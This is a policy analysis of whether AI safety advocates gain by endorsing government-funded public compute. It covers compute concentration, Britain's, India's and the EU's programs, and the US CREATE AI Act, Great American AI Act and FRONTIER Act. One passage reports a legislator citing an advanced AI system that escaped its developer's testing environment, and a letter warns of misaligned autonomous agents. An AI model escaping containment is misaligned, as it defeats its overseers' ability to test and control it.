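# Public compute as a political concession in AI safety advocacy

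## What public compute is and what safety advocates might gain by backing it

Public compute is computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) that a government owns, funds or subsidizes for users who could not otherwise afford it. Universities, startups, developers of freely downloadable models and poorer countries have reasons to want it. Britain, India, the European Union and the United States run programs that supply it. Some safety advocates, meaning organizations that campaign for measures against catastrophic harm from advanced AI, have also endorsed such programs.

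Safety advocates mainly want frontier oversight, meaning legal duties on the developers of the most capable AI models, such as risk assessments, incident reports and outside audits. Public compute does not obviously help with that. It could even do harm, because some recipients will use it for capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able rather than safer. An advocate may endorse public compute in the hope of winning allies for oversight, or simply because it looks like good policy, so an endorsement alone does not show that the advocate is acting strategically.

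### Why frontier training sits with a few firms

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialized chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), housed by the thousand in data centers. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, using enormous quantities of data. Running the model for users requires more chips for as long as the service lasts.

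Analysts measure mixed fleets of chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million units, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide, but no plausible correction would put a university close to these totals. The computing professors Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. In 2024, industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models, and none were identified as coming from academia.

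Compute is concentrated in large firms mostly because it is so expensive. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion up front, and OpenAI's fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. These costs favor firms that can finance them internally or reserve scarce chips years ahead. The advantage also compounds. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how firms use compute to build better models, which attract customers, and then spend the revenue on more compute.

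One big machine would not close the gap with AI companies, because a university with enough chips for one final training run would still lack the compute for the experiments needed to plan it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that the run that produces a released model took about 10% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12% at the Chinese firm Z.ai and 23% at its rival MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released. A developer who learns from the leaders' results can skip much of this exploration and so reach a given level of capability for less money than the leaders spent. But Denain and Wu call their evidence on this inconclusive, since MiniMax fits the pattern and Z.ai does not.

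OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A separate Epoch AI estimate suggests that the five leading developers together probably use less than half of the total. A government that wants to supply researchers can therefore find chips on the market, but universities lack the money for a large block of them.

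### Three forms of provision

*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, loosely defines public compute as any use of government funds to give particular groups access to computing resources. A government can buy a cluster, link many machines into a shared service, or pay part of the cost of using private data centers.

Britain's Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is a state-funded cluster. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly comparable to an H100, so even SpaceXAI's fleet is more than a hundred times larger. According to OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), small companies can get up to 20,000 GPU hours over three months and first-time users up to 10,000, while larger research partnerships can get between 50,000 and 150,000 over six months. The largest award equals about 34 chips running continuously for six months, which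 is a lot for a professor with four GPUs but very little for a frontier lab.

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, is a federated research cloud. The EU and participating states share the cost of supercomputers in several countries, and researchers anywhere in the union apply through a common system. Its operating machines held 30,324 GPUs in January 2026, with another 27,104 on the way, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026). They had served 2,334 projects since the end of 2021. The EU is also setting up 19 "AI Factories" around the machines to give startups and small firms free technical support, and 13 smaller "antennas" to give countries without a suitable machine remote access to one. The pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) combines government machines with donated commercial credits. *Building Public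 Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) puts its scale at roughly 5,000 H100s.

India subsidizes computing time on chips owned by private companies. The companies bid to supply it, the lowest bid sets the price, and approved users pay less than that price. *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) reports a minister's statement to parliament that the pool had 38,231 GPUs in March 2026, at about 65 rupees an hour. The average winning bid had been nearly 115 rupees, which implies a subsidy of about 50 rupees an hour.

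Demand has been lower than hoped. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the government had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects by August. That would keep the whole pool busy for about ten days, though the total may not include 20 proposals for home-grown foundation models, which the government lists separately. A senior official admitted in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) that uptake was too low, and the suppliers may now sell spare capacity abroad. In the latest round, the government will buy five years of time on 10,000 new GPUs in advance and allocate it as applicants appear.

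### What the possible allies want

Academics want chips on terms that leave them independent, and the terms seem to matter. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) linked the funding acknowledgments of 104,226 scientific papers to how each paper used AI models. Cloud credits from industry were associated with closed models, which researchers can reach only through a company's interface. Donated hardware and supercomputer time were associated with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, and with papers that build on a model rather than only apply one. These associations may arise because scientists who already meant to modify a model sought out hardware. Still, a professor who wants to examine a model's internals has good reason to prefer a public computer to cloud credits from the company that sells the model.

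Academics' distrust of AI oversight begins with distrust of the people who propose it. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that most academics regarded research on catastrophic AI risk as "very fringe" until quite recently, and the Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about a religious recruiter. According to the article, the field often publishes outside peer review and depends on a small circle of donors, including Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder. Someone who doubts the research will probably doubt a law based on it. But the hostility is fading. Saphra also called safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students, and if academics are changing their minds on their own, there is less reason to offer them public compute for their support.

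Open-source developers need compute because open models are expensive to train and the return on them is uncertain. Of the three groups, they make the sharpest case against frontier oversight. Asawa and Gonzalez, two researchers who side with neither camp, summarize that case in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026). On this view, safety warnings serve to restrict competition, whether or not they are sincere, and the greatest danger is that a few companies will control a transformative technology. There is also a practical conflict that free compute would not settle. Asawa and Gonzalez note that nobody yet has a way to enforce safeguards on an open-weight model after its release, so a law that holds developers liable for later misuse could amount to a ban on open release.

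For governments of developing countries, the concern is dependence on foreign technology. India's government describes its program as a way to reduce that reliance. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) calls for public facilities whose mandates explicitly cover developing countries' needs, with development banks and donors sharing the cost. Some data support the concern. Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that among Global South papers that engaged with AI models, the share relying solely on a company's interface rose from 0.4% to 10%, the highest of any group. Governments with this concern would probably distrust rules written in Washington or Brussels that limit which models they may download.

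India's idle chips suggest that demand for public compute has limits. Europeans are also debating whether there is enough private demand to justify their AI Factories. A think tank called interface argues that it is more useful to ask for whom, in what form and on what conditions to build. Offering compute will win little goodwill from people who are short of something else, such as engineers or data.

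### The case for the trade

Safety rules can be criticized for entrenching large firms, since the companies that warn most knowledgeably about dangerous models are also the ones best able to afford compliance. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) treats the influence of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over AI policy as a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer its own regulation. An advocate who also backs public compute can reply that they want to place duties on the biggest developers and give resources to everyone else.

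Public compute is a weak reply in economic terms. OpenAI's capacity grew about seventeenfold in two years. The UK government promises in its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) to expand the national AI resource twentyfold over five years, but from a base hundreds of times smaller than OpenAI's. Davies and Vipra add that clusters built for AI can entrench monopolies unless governments also intervene in the market, and that vouchers may just subsidize incumbents. The reply could still work politically, because it publicly aligns advocates with smaller organizations.

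Public compute can also win legislators' votes because it offers local benefits across the country, which audits of a few California companies do not. ACCESS, an older computing program of the US National Science Foundation, has served more than 2,000 institutions in all 50 states, so nearly every legislator represents a university that stands to gain.

Backing public compute may gain safety advocates more in expert support than in votes. Asawa and Gonzalez argue that regulation will fail as long as almost everyone who understands frontier models works for a frontier lab, because lawmakers then have to take advice from the companies they regulate. Academics with substantial compute could testify from experience, and a professor's support for an audit requirement is harder to dismiss as self-interest than a lab's.

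The remaining argument, which doesn't depend on a political bargain, is that independent testers need compute to do their jobs. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, examined how many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) AI agents needed to solve 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, and found that longer tasks took more. A tester with a fixed token budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first and can underestimate the model's abilities, which is dangerous.

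A tester with a public cluster can study any open-weight model, but can study a closed frontier model only on its developer's terms. Asawa and Gonzalez point out that private labs still decide who gets access, when, and how much of an evaluation becomes public. Audits of closed models need structured access, which a law or an agreement can provide but a larger cluster cannot. Structured access means a controlled interface through which outsiders can use or study a model without receiving a copy.

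### The case against it

Public compute supports capabilities research, and many of its supporters want it to. Asawa and Gonzalez, who take safety seriously, ask for public-interest institutions that would advance AI capabilities as well as study safety. In academia, the hardware and supercomputer time that Trišović and Sivaloganathan studied was associated with papers that extend models, which also suggests that public compute would support capabilities work. Some of that work will be harmless or useful, such as a better model of protein folding. Some will produce general methods that frontier labs can adopt the week after publication and run on a million chips, even if the public cluster used to develop them is small.

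A recipient can also take the compute and give nothing in return. A computer science department that receives GPU hours can later testify against an audit bill, and no association of academics or open-source developers can prevent its members from doing so. Governments weaken the bargain further by building clusters for their own reasons. Neither Britain nor India needed a safety organization's support to begin. Britain justifies its expansion by growth and scientific leadership, and India by self-reliance.

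The third drawback is that backing public compute makes the safety message harder to defend. A campaign that says AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe has to explain why taxpayers should buy more compute, the main ingredient in that advance. It can consistently answer that the danger lies at the frontier, and that a few thousand chips for universities fall far short of it. But that answer takes longer to explain than an accusation of hypocrisy. Nobody has a good measure of how much this hurts a campaign, but it probably hurts groups that ask for a halt the most and groups that ask for audits the least.

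### When the trade pays

These considerations fit into one inequality. Let Δp be the rise in the chance that an oversight law passes, V the value of that law, S the direct safety benefit of the compute (better-equipped testers, for example) and R the risk it adds. The trade pays if

Δp × V + S > R.

Each term includes only the difference the advocates' support makes. If a cluster would have been built without their support, neither its risks nor its benefits are counted.

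To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose the law reduces harm by 1,000 units, and the compute brings 5 units of direct benefit but adds 30 units of risk.

| Rise in the chance of passage (invented) | Δp × V | Plus direct benefit | Added risk | Does the trade pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 5 | 30 | No |
| 2 points | 20 | 25 | 30 | No |
| 3 points | 30 | 35 | 30 | Yes |
| 8 points | 80 | 85 | 30 | Yes |

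The trade breaks even when Δp is (R − S) / V, or 2.5 percentage points. The result depends mainly on the political term, Δp × V, and less on the risk and the direct benefit. If Δp is 8 points, the trade is still worthwhile even if the risk doubles to 60 and the direct benefit falls to zero. If Δp is zero, the trade is not worthwhile even if the risk halves to 15 and the direct benefit doubles to 10.

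That result depends on the example's assumption that the law is worth far more than the cluster can help or hurt, which an advocate should check. For a weak law worth 100 units, the chance of passage would need to rise by 25 points. Backing the cluster can also lower that chance, if its cost drives off legislators who would have accepted audits alone. If S exceeds R from the start, the compute deserves support even with no political return, and advocates give nothing up by backing it.

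That last case is why the word "concession" needs a strict meaning. A concession must set back the giver's own aims and deliver something that would not have happened anyway. A group that believes public clusters make the world safer on balance concedes nothing by supporting one, and neither does a group that applauds a cluster the treasury has already funded. If an endorsement makes a planned cluster larger or earlier, only the added capacity or the time gained counts. A real concession is uncomfortable because advocates have something to offer only when their backing changes the outcome, and they are then partly responsible for the added risk.

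Political scientists have long studied how such bargains hold together. William Riker's *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) analyzes side payments, the benefits that a coalition's organizers give members for joining, and argues that organizers tend to recruit only as many members as they think they need to win. Diana Evans's *Greasing the Wheels* (2004) describes how congressional leaders attach local projects to a broad bill to win votes for it. Public compute could be a project of that sort, but safety advocates have no computing chips to give away and no votes in the legislature. They can only lobby for someone else's appropriation and hope that professors or developers will lobby for the advocates' bill in return. Because the exchange is so indirect, each side would find it hard to tell whether the other had kept the deal.

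Timing makes it harder to trade public compute for safety rules, because whoever receives their concession first can walk away, unless the parties expect to deal with each other again. Bundling both measures in one bill prevents this, since a legislator who wants the computing cluster must also vote for the safety audits. But bundling also lets the opponents of each measure combine, and it exposes both measures to a single veto. Even if the bill becomes law, it may deliver only the audits, because audit duties stay in force while a cluster needs money every year. California's SB 53, for example, provided for a public cluster called CalCompute but did not fund it.

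## The US National AI Research Resource: endorsed alone, then written into an oversight bill

Congress has considered public compute both as a standalone bill and as part of a larger bill on frontier AI oversight. The standalone bill, the CREATE AI Act, would make the NAIRR pilot a permanent institution. Several safety advocates endorsed it in 2024, alongside software trade associations. In June 2026, two House members included the same measure in a draft bill that would also subject the largest AI developers to audits and suspend some state AI laws. Seven weeks later, they introduced the oversight provisions as a bill without the NAIRR measure.

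### What the CREATE AI Act would set up

A task force that Congress authorized in 2020 recommended a permanent NAIRR in January 2023, and members of both chambers introduced the first CREATE AI Act that year. The bill cleared a committee in each chamber in 2024 but never became law. In March 2025, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced it in the House as the *CREATE AI Act of 2025*. They argued that cutting-edge AI research needs large amounts of compute and data, which often only very large technology companies have.

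This text would give the National Science Foundation (NSF) a year to establish the NAIRR. A committee of federal agencies, chaired by the president's science office, would approve the NAIRR's plan and review its budget. A small office inside the NSF would supervise the NAIRR, and a nongovernmental operator chosen by competition would run it day to day. Users would apply through one portal for computing time, datasets, training courses and testbeds (facilities for measuring how AI systems perform). The NAIRR would also offer an interface for structured access to AI models, but the bill does not require developers to make their models available through it.

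Researchers, teachers and students could apply if they worked in the United States for a university, a nonprofit, a federal agency or a federally funded research center. People at small businesses could apply if the business had already received federal money. Most startups would not qualify without a government grant, and a developer of open-weight models would need a university or nonprofit affiliation. The NSF and the science office could add other categories. The bill would exclude anyone who works for certain foreign governments.

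The bill authorizes no funding. Its sponsors added a provision allowing private donations of cash and services so that the NAIRR could work without "a massive new federal expenditure," the Computing Research Association reported in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025). The association, which represents academic computer scientists, worried that if Congress appropriated nothing, the NSF would have to take the running costs from its other programs, and that donations would probably not make up the difference. Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the sponsors, put $30 million for the NAIRR into a spending bill for fiscal year 2025, according to his office's *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*. That is less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of a one-gigawatt data center.

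### The clause for safety research, and how it disappeared

The 2025 House bill included a form of reserved access, a rule that sets aside part of a public cluster for a stated purpose. It required the managers to consider, when allocating computing time, whether a project concerned privacy, ethics, safety, security, risk mitigation or the trustworthiness of AI systems. They also had to give "a significant percentage" of each year's compute to projects mainly about those topics. If demand exceeded supply, these projects would get priority in the ranking of applications.

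This promise was weaker than it sounds, because the bill put no number on "significant." Its list of topics also ended with any other topic showing that a project is in the public interest, which could cover medical imaging or crop forecasting. If the managers had settled on 10% of a NAIRR the size of the pilot, those roughly 500 chips would have meant a great deal to academic safety researchers. But the managers could have met the requirement entirely with privacy studies, and nobody could have shown that they had broken the law.

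A neighboring provision may have mattered more than the reserved share. Managers would have had to screen applications, and audit research done on the NAIRR, for safety, security, ethics and privacy problems in the AI systems that users built. The audits would have lowered the risk added by the compute, while the reserved share would have raised its direct safety benefit.

The current stand-alone bills include neither the priority for safety work nor the audits of research. U.S. Senators Todd Young, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Cory Booker introduced a shorter version, the *CREATE AI Act* (2026), on April 29, 2026. Heinrich's announcement still described the older design, listing four goals that included safe and trustworthy AI and the testing of AI systems. The Senate text has two goals, to advance AI research and to train workers.

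When the House Science Committee took up the 2025 bill in June, Obernolte replaced its whole text. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) shares several phrases with the Senate bill, so its drafters probably worked from that bill. The substitute omits the reserved share, the priority ranking and the audits of research. It keeps safety training for new users and a duty to review the NAIRR's own resources for concerns such as safety and ethics. This review is supposed to follow the rules in a later section, but that section has none on safety or ethics.

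Under the substitute, the NSF director must also find the pilot successful before the NSF can establish the NAIRR. The committee adopted the substitute by voice vote, so there is no record of how individual members voted. The House Science Committee's summary of the session describes the substitute as making "conforming and technical changes."

A version of the clause appears in the oversight draft that Obernolte released that same month with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Section 423 of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* copies most of the 2025 bill, including the "significant percentage" and the priority ranking. It narrows the topics to the safety and security of AI systems, but still allows any other topic in the public interest. It also makes young companies eligible without requiring a federal grant.

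| Text | Reserved share and priority for safety work | Companies that qualify | When the NAIRR would start |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, March 2025 | Yes, alongside privacy, ethics and other public-interest topics | Small businesses with federal funding | Within a year |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | No | Small businesses with federal funding | Within a year |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Yes, alongside other public-interest topics | Firms under seven years old with fewer than 500 employees, and designated startups | Within a year |
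| House committee substitute, June 2026 | No | Small businesses with federal funding | If the NSF finds the pilot successful |

Obernolte put the clause into one text and left it out of another within three weeks. He may have wanted to keep the stand-alone bill as short as possible so that it would pass more easily. Safety advocates who endorsed the CREATE AI Act to support safety research now have a bill that guarantees them no share of the compute.

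### Who endorsed the bill, and on what grounds

Trade associations led the early campaign. On November 15, 2023, thirteen organizations asked House members to cosponsor the bill in a letter published by Chamber of Progress (2023), a technology industry group. The signatories included TechNet, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), the Federation of American Scientists, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They argued that the NAIRR would make startups more competitive, let smaller public universities and community colleges give students practical training, and help the United States compete with China. They mentioned safety mainly in a stock phrase about tools for developing "safe and trustworthy" AI.

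Fourteen organizations repeated these arguments in a letter on September 26, 2024 (SIIA, 2024). They wanted Congress to pass the bill, which by then had 67 House cosponsors, either on its own or as part of must-pass legislation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that also campaigns for federal AI safety rules, signed the letter. Its president, Brad Carson, gave similar reasons when the bill advanced in 2026, saying that it would give more Americans a seat at the table, speed up innovation and democratize AI development. His statement, reported in MacKenzie's *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*, does not mention safety research or the missing clause.

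A different argument appears in the letter of November 21, 2024, which SIIA (2024) has also published. Eleven organizations signed it, including four that work on catastrophic risk: the Center for AI Policy, Encode Justice, Global Shield and the Future of Life Institute. The other signatories included ARI, SIIA, the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and a Catholic social justice lobby. The signatories warned of AI-powered terrorism, bioweapons and "misaligned autonomous AI agents," and urged congressional leaders to finish several pending bills before the session ended. They wrote that the CREATE AI Act belonged on the list because it would give researchers the compute to analyze new models and understand their risks.

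That argument is based on the direct benefit of the compute, and it was consistent with the bill at the time. The Computing Research Association described the 2025 version as similar to its predecessor except for the power to accept donations, so the bill these groups endorsed very probably contained the safety clause.

The Future of Life Institute had already set out its own position on June 17, 2024, in *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap*, a long list of mostly demanding recommendations to Congress. The paper recommends licensing of the most advanced systems, independent audits, an authority that could block a release, and strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was not careless. It also recommends that Congress pursue "public options" such as the NAIRR to "democratize AI development and combat concentration of power."

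The institute wanted new money for the NAIRR to go into secure facilities where academics and civil society could test models. It suggested that companies receiving government funds for powerful models might give outsiders structured access through the NAIRR, which the research group GovAI had also proposed. It also imagined the NAIRR supporting publicly funded models and services as an alternative to corporate ones. Building those would be capabilities work, though the institute wanted it to prioritize safety and oversight.

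### Whether anyone offered a trade

None of these documents offers support for public compute in return for support for oversight. The Future of Life Institute's recommendations come closest to a trade. The NAIRR appears in their chapter on open-source AI, directly after proposals that developers of open-weight models would dislike: mandatory testing in secure environments, power to suspend a release, and liability for misuse. The institute argues that open release spreads power less than its supporters believe, and that public infrastructure is a better way to do so. It addresses Congress rather than the developers, asks nothing of them, and says it wants the public option for its own sake, though a reader could take the offer as compensation for what they stand to lose.

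The signatories of the November 2024 letter asked for little that would require a concession. Besides the CREATE AI Act, they wanted long-term support for the federal standards agency's work on responsible AI, and rules for the government's own use of AI. None of the bills, as they described them, placed a duty on frontier developers. This also explains why SIIA, the software industry's association, could join catastrophic-risk groups in signing a letter that warned of misaligned agents. Because signing appeared to place no burden on SIIA's members, its signature is weak evidence that public compute can win allies for audits.

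The letters show that each group publicly supported the bill on its merits and without conditions. No signatory said that the NAIRR would set back its own aims, so none of the endorsements is a documented concession. The letters do not rule out a private deal, because a signatory that had agreed to back the bill in exchange for a favor would still write about students and competitiveness.

### The objection that cloud companies would gain

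Some critics of large technology firms doubted that the NAIRR would reduce those firms' power at all. In 2021 the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research organizations that study technology's social effects, told the task force planning the NAIRR that a national research cloud would probably run on infrastructure licensed from the companies that already dominate the market. They said public money would then strengthen those companies in the name of democratizing AI.

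The bill's wording gives the objection some support. The 2025 House version requires the NAIRR to include services from commercial cloud providers, and all the later texts provide for contributions from outside government. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that urged Congress in November 2024 to pass and fund the bill. Contributed cloud credits might also steer researchers toward closed models, given the association Trišović and Sivaloganathan found.

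However, the 2025 bill also requires machines outside the commercial cloud, and the pilot already uses government supercomputers. The Great American AI Act draft forbids relying exclusively on any single commercial provider. Even without a public program, many researchers depend on credits that cloud companies hand out as they please. A public body could at least allocate those credits on scientific merit. The Open Markets Institute's signature on the November 2024 letter suggests that opponents of monopoly can accept this reasoning.

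The reply is stronger if Congress funds the NAIRR, because the NSF can then buy or build machines that no cloud company controls. Without that money, the NAIRR will consist largely of existing government machines and whatever companies choose to donate. The donors would then receive no subsidy, but they would gain future customers and some influence over which tools researchers learn to use. Some safety advocates support public compute to show that they are not serving the largest AI firms, and that support would be less convincing if those firms supplied the compute.

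### Section 423 of the Great American AI Act

According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan released their draft on June 4, 2026, with a joint article arguing that AI policy will last only if both parties write it. The draft is the clearest federal case of bundling public compute with frontier oversight.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They would have to report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. They would also have to hire a CAISI-licensed auditor to judge whether they were following the plan and whether it was good enough. Fines could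 reach $1 million a day, and employees who reported violations would be protected from retaliation.

In a trade of sorts, the draft includes a three-year preemption, meaning that federal law would override state and local laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI, and general laws would still apply to AI companies.

The NAIRR comes much later in the draft, between a program of prize competitions and a study of liquid cooling. The draft authorizes $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. It authorizes no sum for the NAIRR, only the acceptance of donations.

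The draft came out of a bargain over preemption. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat to join a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos had moved her to support one. Many companies wanted preemption, and safety advocates wanted audits. Neither sponsor's reported reasons for the deal involve public compute.

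Most of the opposition concerned the draft's preemption of state laws. The Washington Examiner collected reactions in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called preemption a "non-starter." The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and a flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no" because it blocked state laws and, in their view, favored the AI industry over workers. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said the draft traded away state protections for children, civil rights and consumers "for nothing in return."

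The audits also had critics. NetChoice, a technology industry group, worried about developers' trade secrets. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen thought the rules would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI Action, supported independent auditors but still wanted the states to lead on AI protections.

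None of the people quoted mentioned the NAIRR, though someone may have welcomed section 423 in a remark the newspaper didn't print. Still, two of the reactions are evidence against the idea that the NAIRR wins allies. Haworth said the public would get "nothing" for giving up state laws, although the draft included a national research cloud. The president of the teachers' federation rejected the draft outright, even though the federation represents many university faculty and staff, who are among the people a NAIRR would serve.

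Section 423 has a parallel in another proposal, which, according to a summary from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, places the NAIRR in the section after one on standard safety tests for frontier models. Legislators evidently find it natural to put the two subjects in one bill. That may be because both count as AI policy, and an author assembling a broad bill includes whatever popular provisions are available.

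### The oversight bill goes ahead without it

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which supplies legislative text for one part of the draft, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill covers frontier developers' duties and a national standard to replace differing state rules. Neither its official title nor the announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), mentions the NAIRR.

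This makes a rough natural experiment. Four other representatives had supported the June draft: Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam. If any of them had needed section 423 to stay in the coalition, they should have dropped out when it was removed, but all four joined Obernolte and Trahan in introducing the July bill. The experiment is imperfect because the NAIRR bill was advancing separately, and a supporter could expect to vote for both. It also doesn't cover members who had yet to take a side.

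The sponsors' stated reasons fit this reading. Houchin pointed to an advanced AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire." Peters wanted one standard instead of fifty. Franklin stressed that the bill left startups alone.

Franklin's point suggests that exempting small developers from regulation is a cheaper way to win them over. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies its main duties only to developers that have trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power and, over three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in development spending face assessments by licensed auditors. A startup that fears regulation gains more from such an exemption than from a chance to apply for GPU hours, and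 the exemption costs taxpayers nothing. It also adds no compute, but it leaves smaller developers unsupervised.

Reactions again focused on oversight and preemption. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier risks because it licenses independent auditors instead of fixing technical standards in law. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected to the preemption and the lack of a whistleblower channel. ARI had endorsed the CREATE AI Act in the same Congress, but neither side used that support to bargain over this bill.

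The bill may also have lost value between June and July. The June draft would have relied on CAISI, an existing center, and authorized money for it. The July bill gives the work to a new under secretary of commerce. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office." It also points out that the under secretary could raise the computing threshold that defines a frontier model but never lower it. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less compute, the law might not cover some of those models.

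All three efforts are unfinished. The House CREATE AI Act has passed the full committee, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026), but still needs a vote of the whole House. AIP's *CREATE AI Act of 2026* (2026) lists introduction as the only action on the Senate version. The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft, and its sponsors have carried its oversight part forward as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action on that bill since it was introduced and sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the same day. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

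### Does unanimous support leave anything to bargain with?

The Science Committee approved the CREATE AI Act 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026. Obernolte told colleagues that without a national AI research resource, advanced AI research might happen only behind closed doors at large companies, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The unanimous vote might suggest that safety advocates can't get anything in exchange for backing the bill.

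The unanimous vote is weak evidence of enthusiasm for the NAIRR in particular. The committee approved ten bills that day, eight unanimously and two with a single dissent. They included measures on data guidelines, AI literacy and the reporting of AI flaws. Unanimity was also easier because the NAIRR bill committed no money. The committee voted down an amendment proposing up to eight AI centers at community colleges, an idea that also appears in the Great American AI Act draft.

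The CREATE AI Act cleared committees in both chambers in 2024 but was not enacted. The Computing Research Association judged in 2025 that it had bipartisan support but would "need to be included in a broader legislative package to advance." Congress has little time for debate and votes, and leaders seldom use it on a small research bill that few people would miss. A popular measure that can't reach a final vote on its own may therefore gain a lot from being included in a larger bill.

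A little arithmetic separates popularity from bargaining value. Let n be how much a legislator values having the NAIRR, and q the chance that it becomes law without the oversight package. Including it makes the package more attractive to that legislator by roughly

n × (1 − q).

Let c be how strongly the legislator objects to everything else in the package. The NAIRR changes the vote only if n × (1 − q) is greater than c.

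Suppose n is 10, an invented figure. If the NAIRR is almost sure to pass anyway (q = 0.9), including it adds only 1 point. If it would probably fail alone (q = 0.2), including it adds 8. The committee's vote shows that hardly anyone gives n a negative value, but it doesn't show that q is high, and the bill's history suggests that q is low. Unanimous support for the NAIRR therefore doesn't mean that including it is worthless.

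The conclusion may still be right, because n is small. The bill offers legislators a structure with no guaranteed funds, so they can't easily promise anything definite to a home university. Roy, the unions and Haworth treat their objections to preemption as decisive, so for them c is far larger than anything a research cloud could offset. The NAIRR's supporters also have another option. The September 2024 letter asked Congress to attach the standalone NAIRR bill to any must-pass legislation, which would make the NAIRR law without requiring its supporters to accept audits or preemption.

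Safety advocates could not offer the NAIRR in a political trade, even if it were valuable, because they do not control the legislation. Obernolte sponsors the House CREATE AI Act and leads both the oversight draft and the FRONTIER Act, so he decides whether to combine the measures. An advocate's endorsement only adds to those already given by major universities and cloud companies.

The advocates' support might affect two narrower disputes. One is over appropriations, where the NAIRR competes with other research for the NSF's budget and a committed ally could change the result. Lobbying for that money would be a real concession from a group that thought the added compute dangerous. The other is over the safety clause, which was removed from the House bill without a recorded vote. The Great American AI Act draft still contains wording that a member could move back into the CREATE AI Act. Restoring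 it would directly improve safety, whether or not any professor or startup later publicly supported audits.

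## California's CalCompute: who supported a safety bill that included public compute

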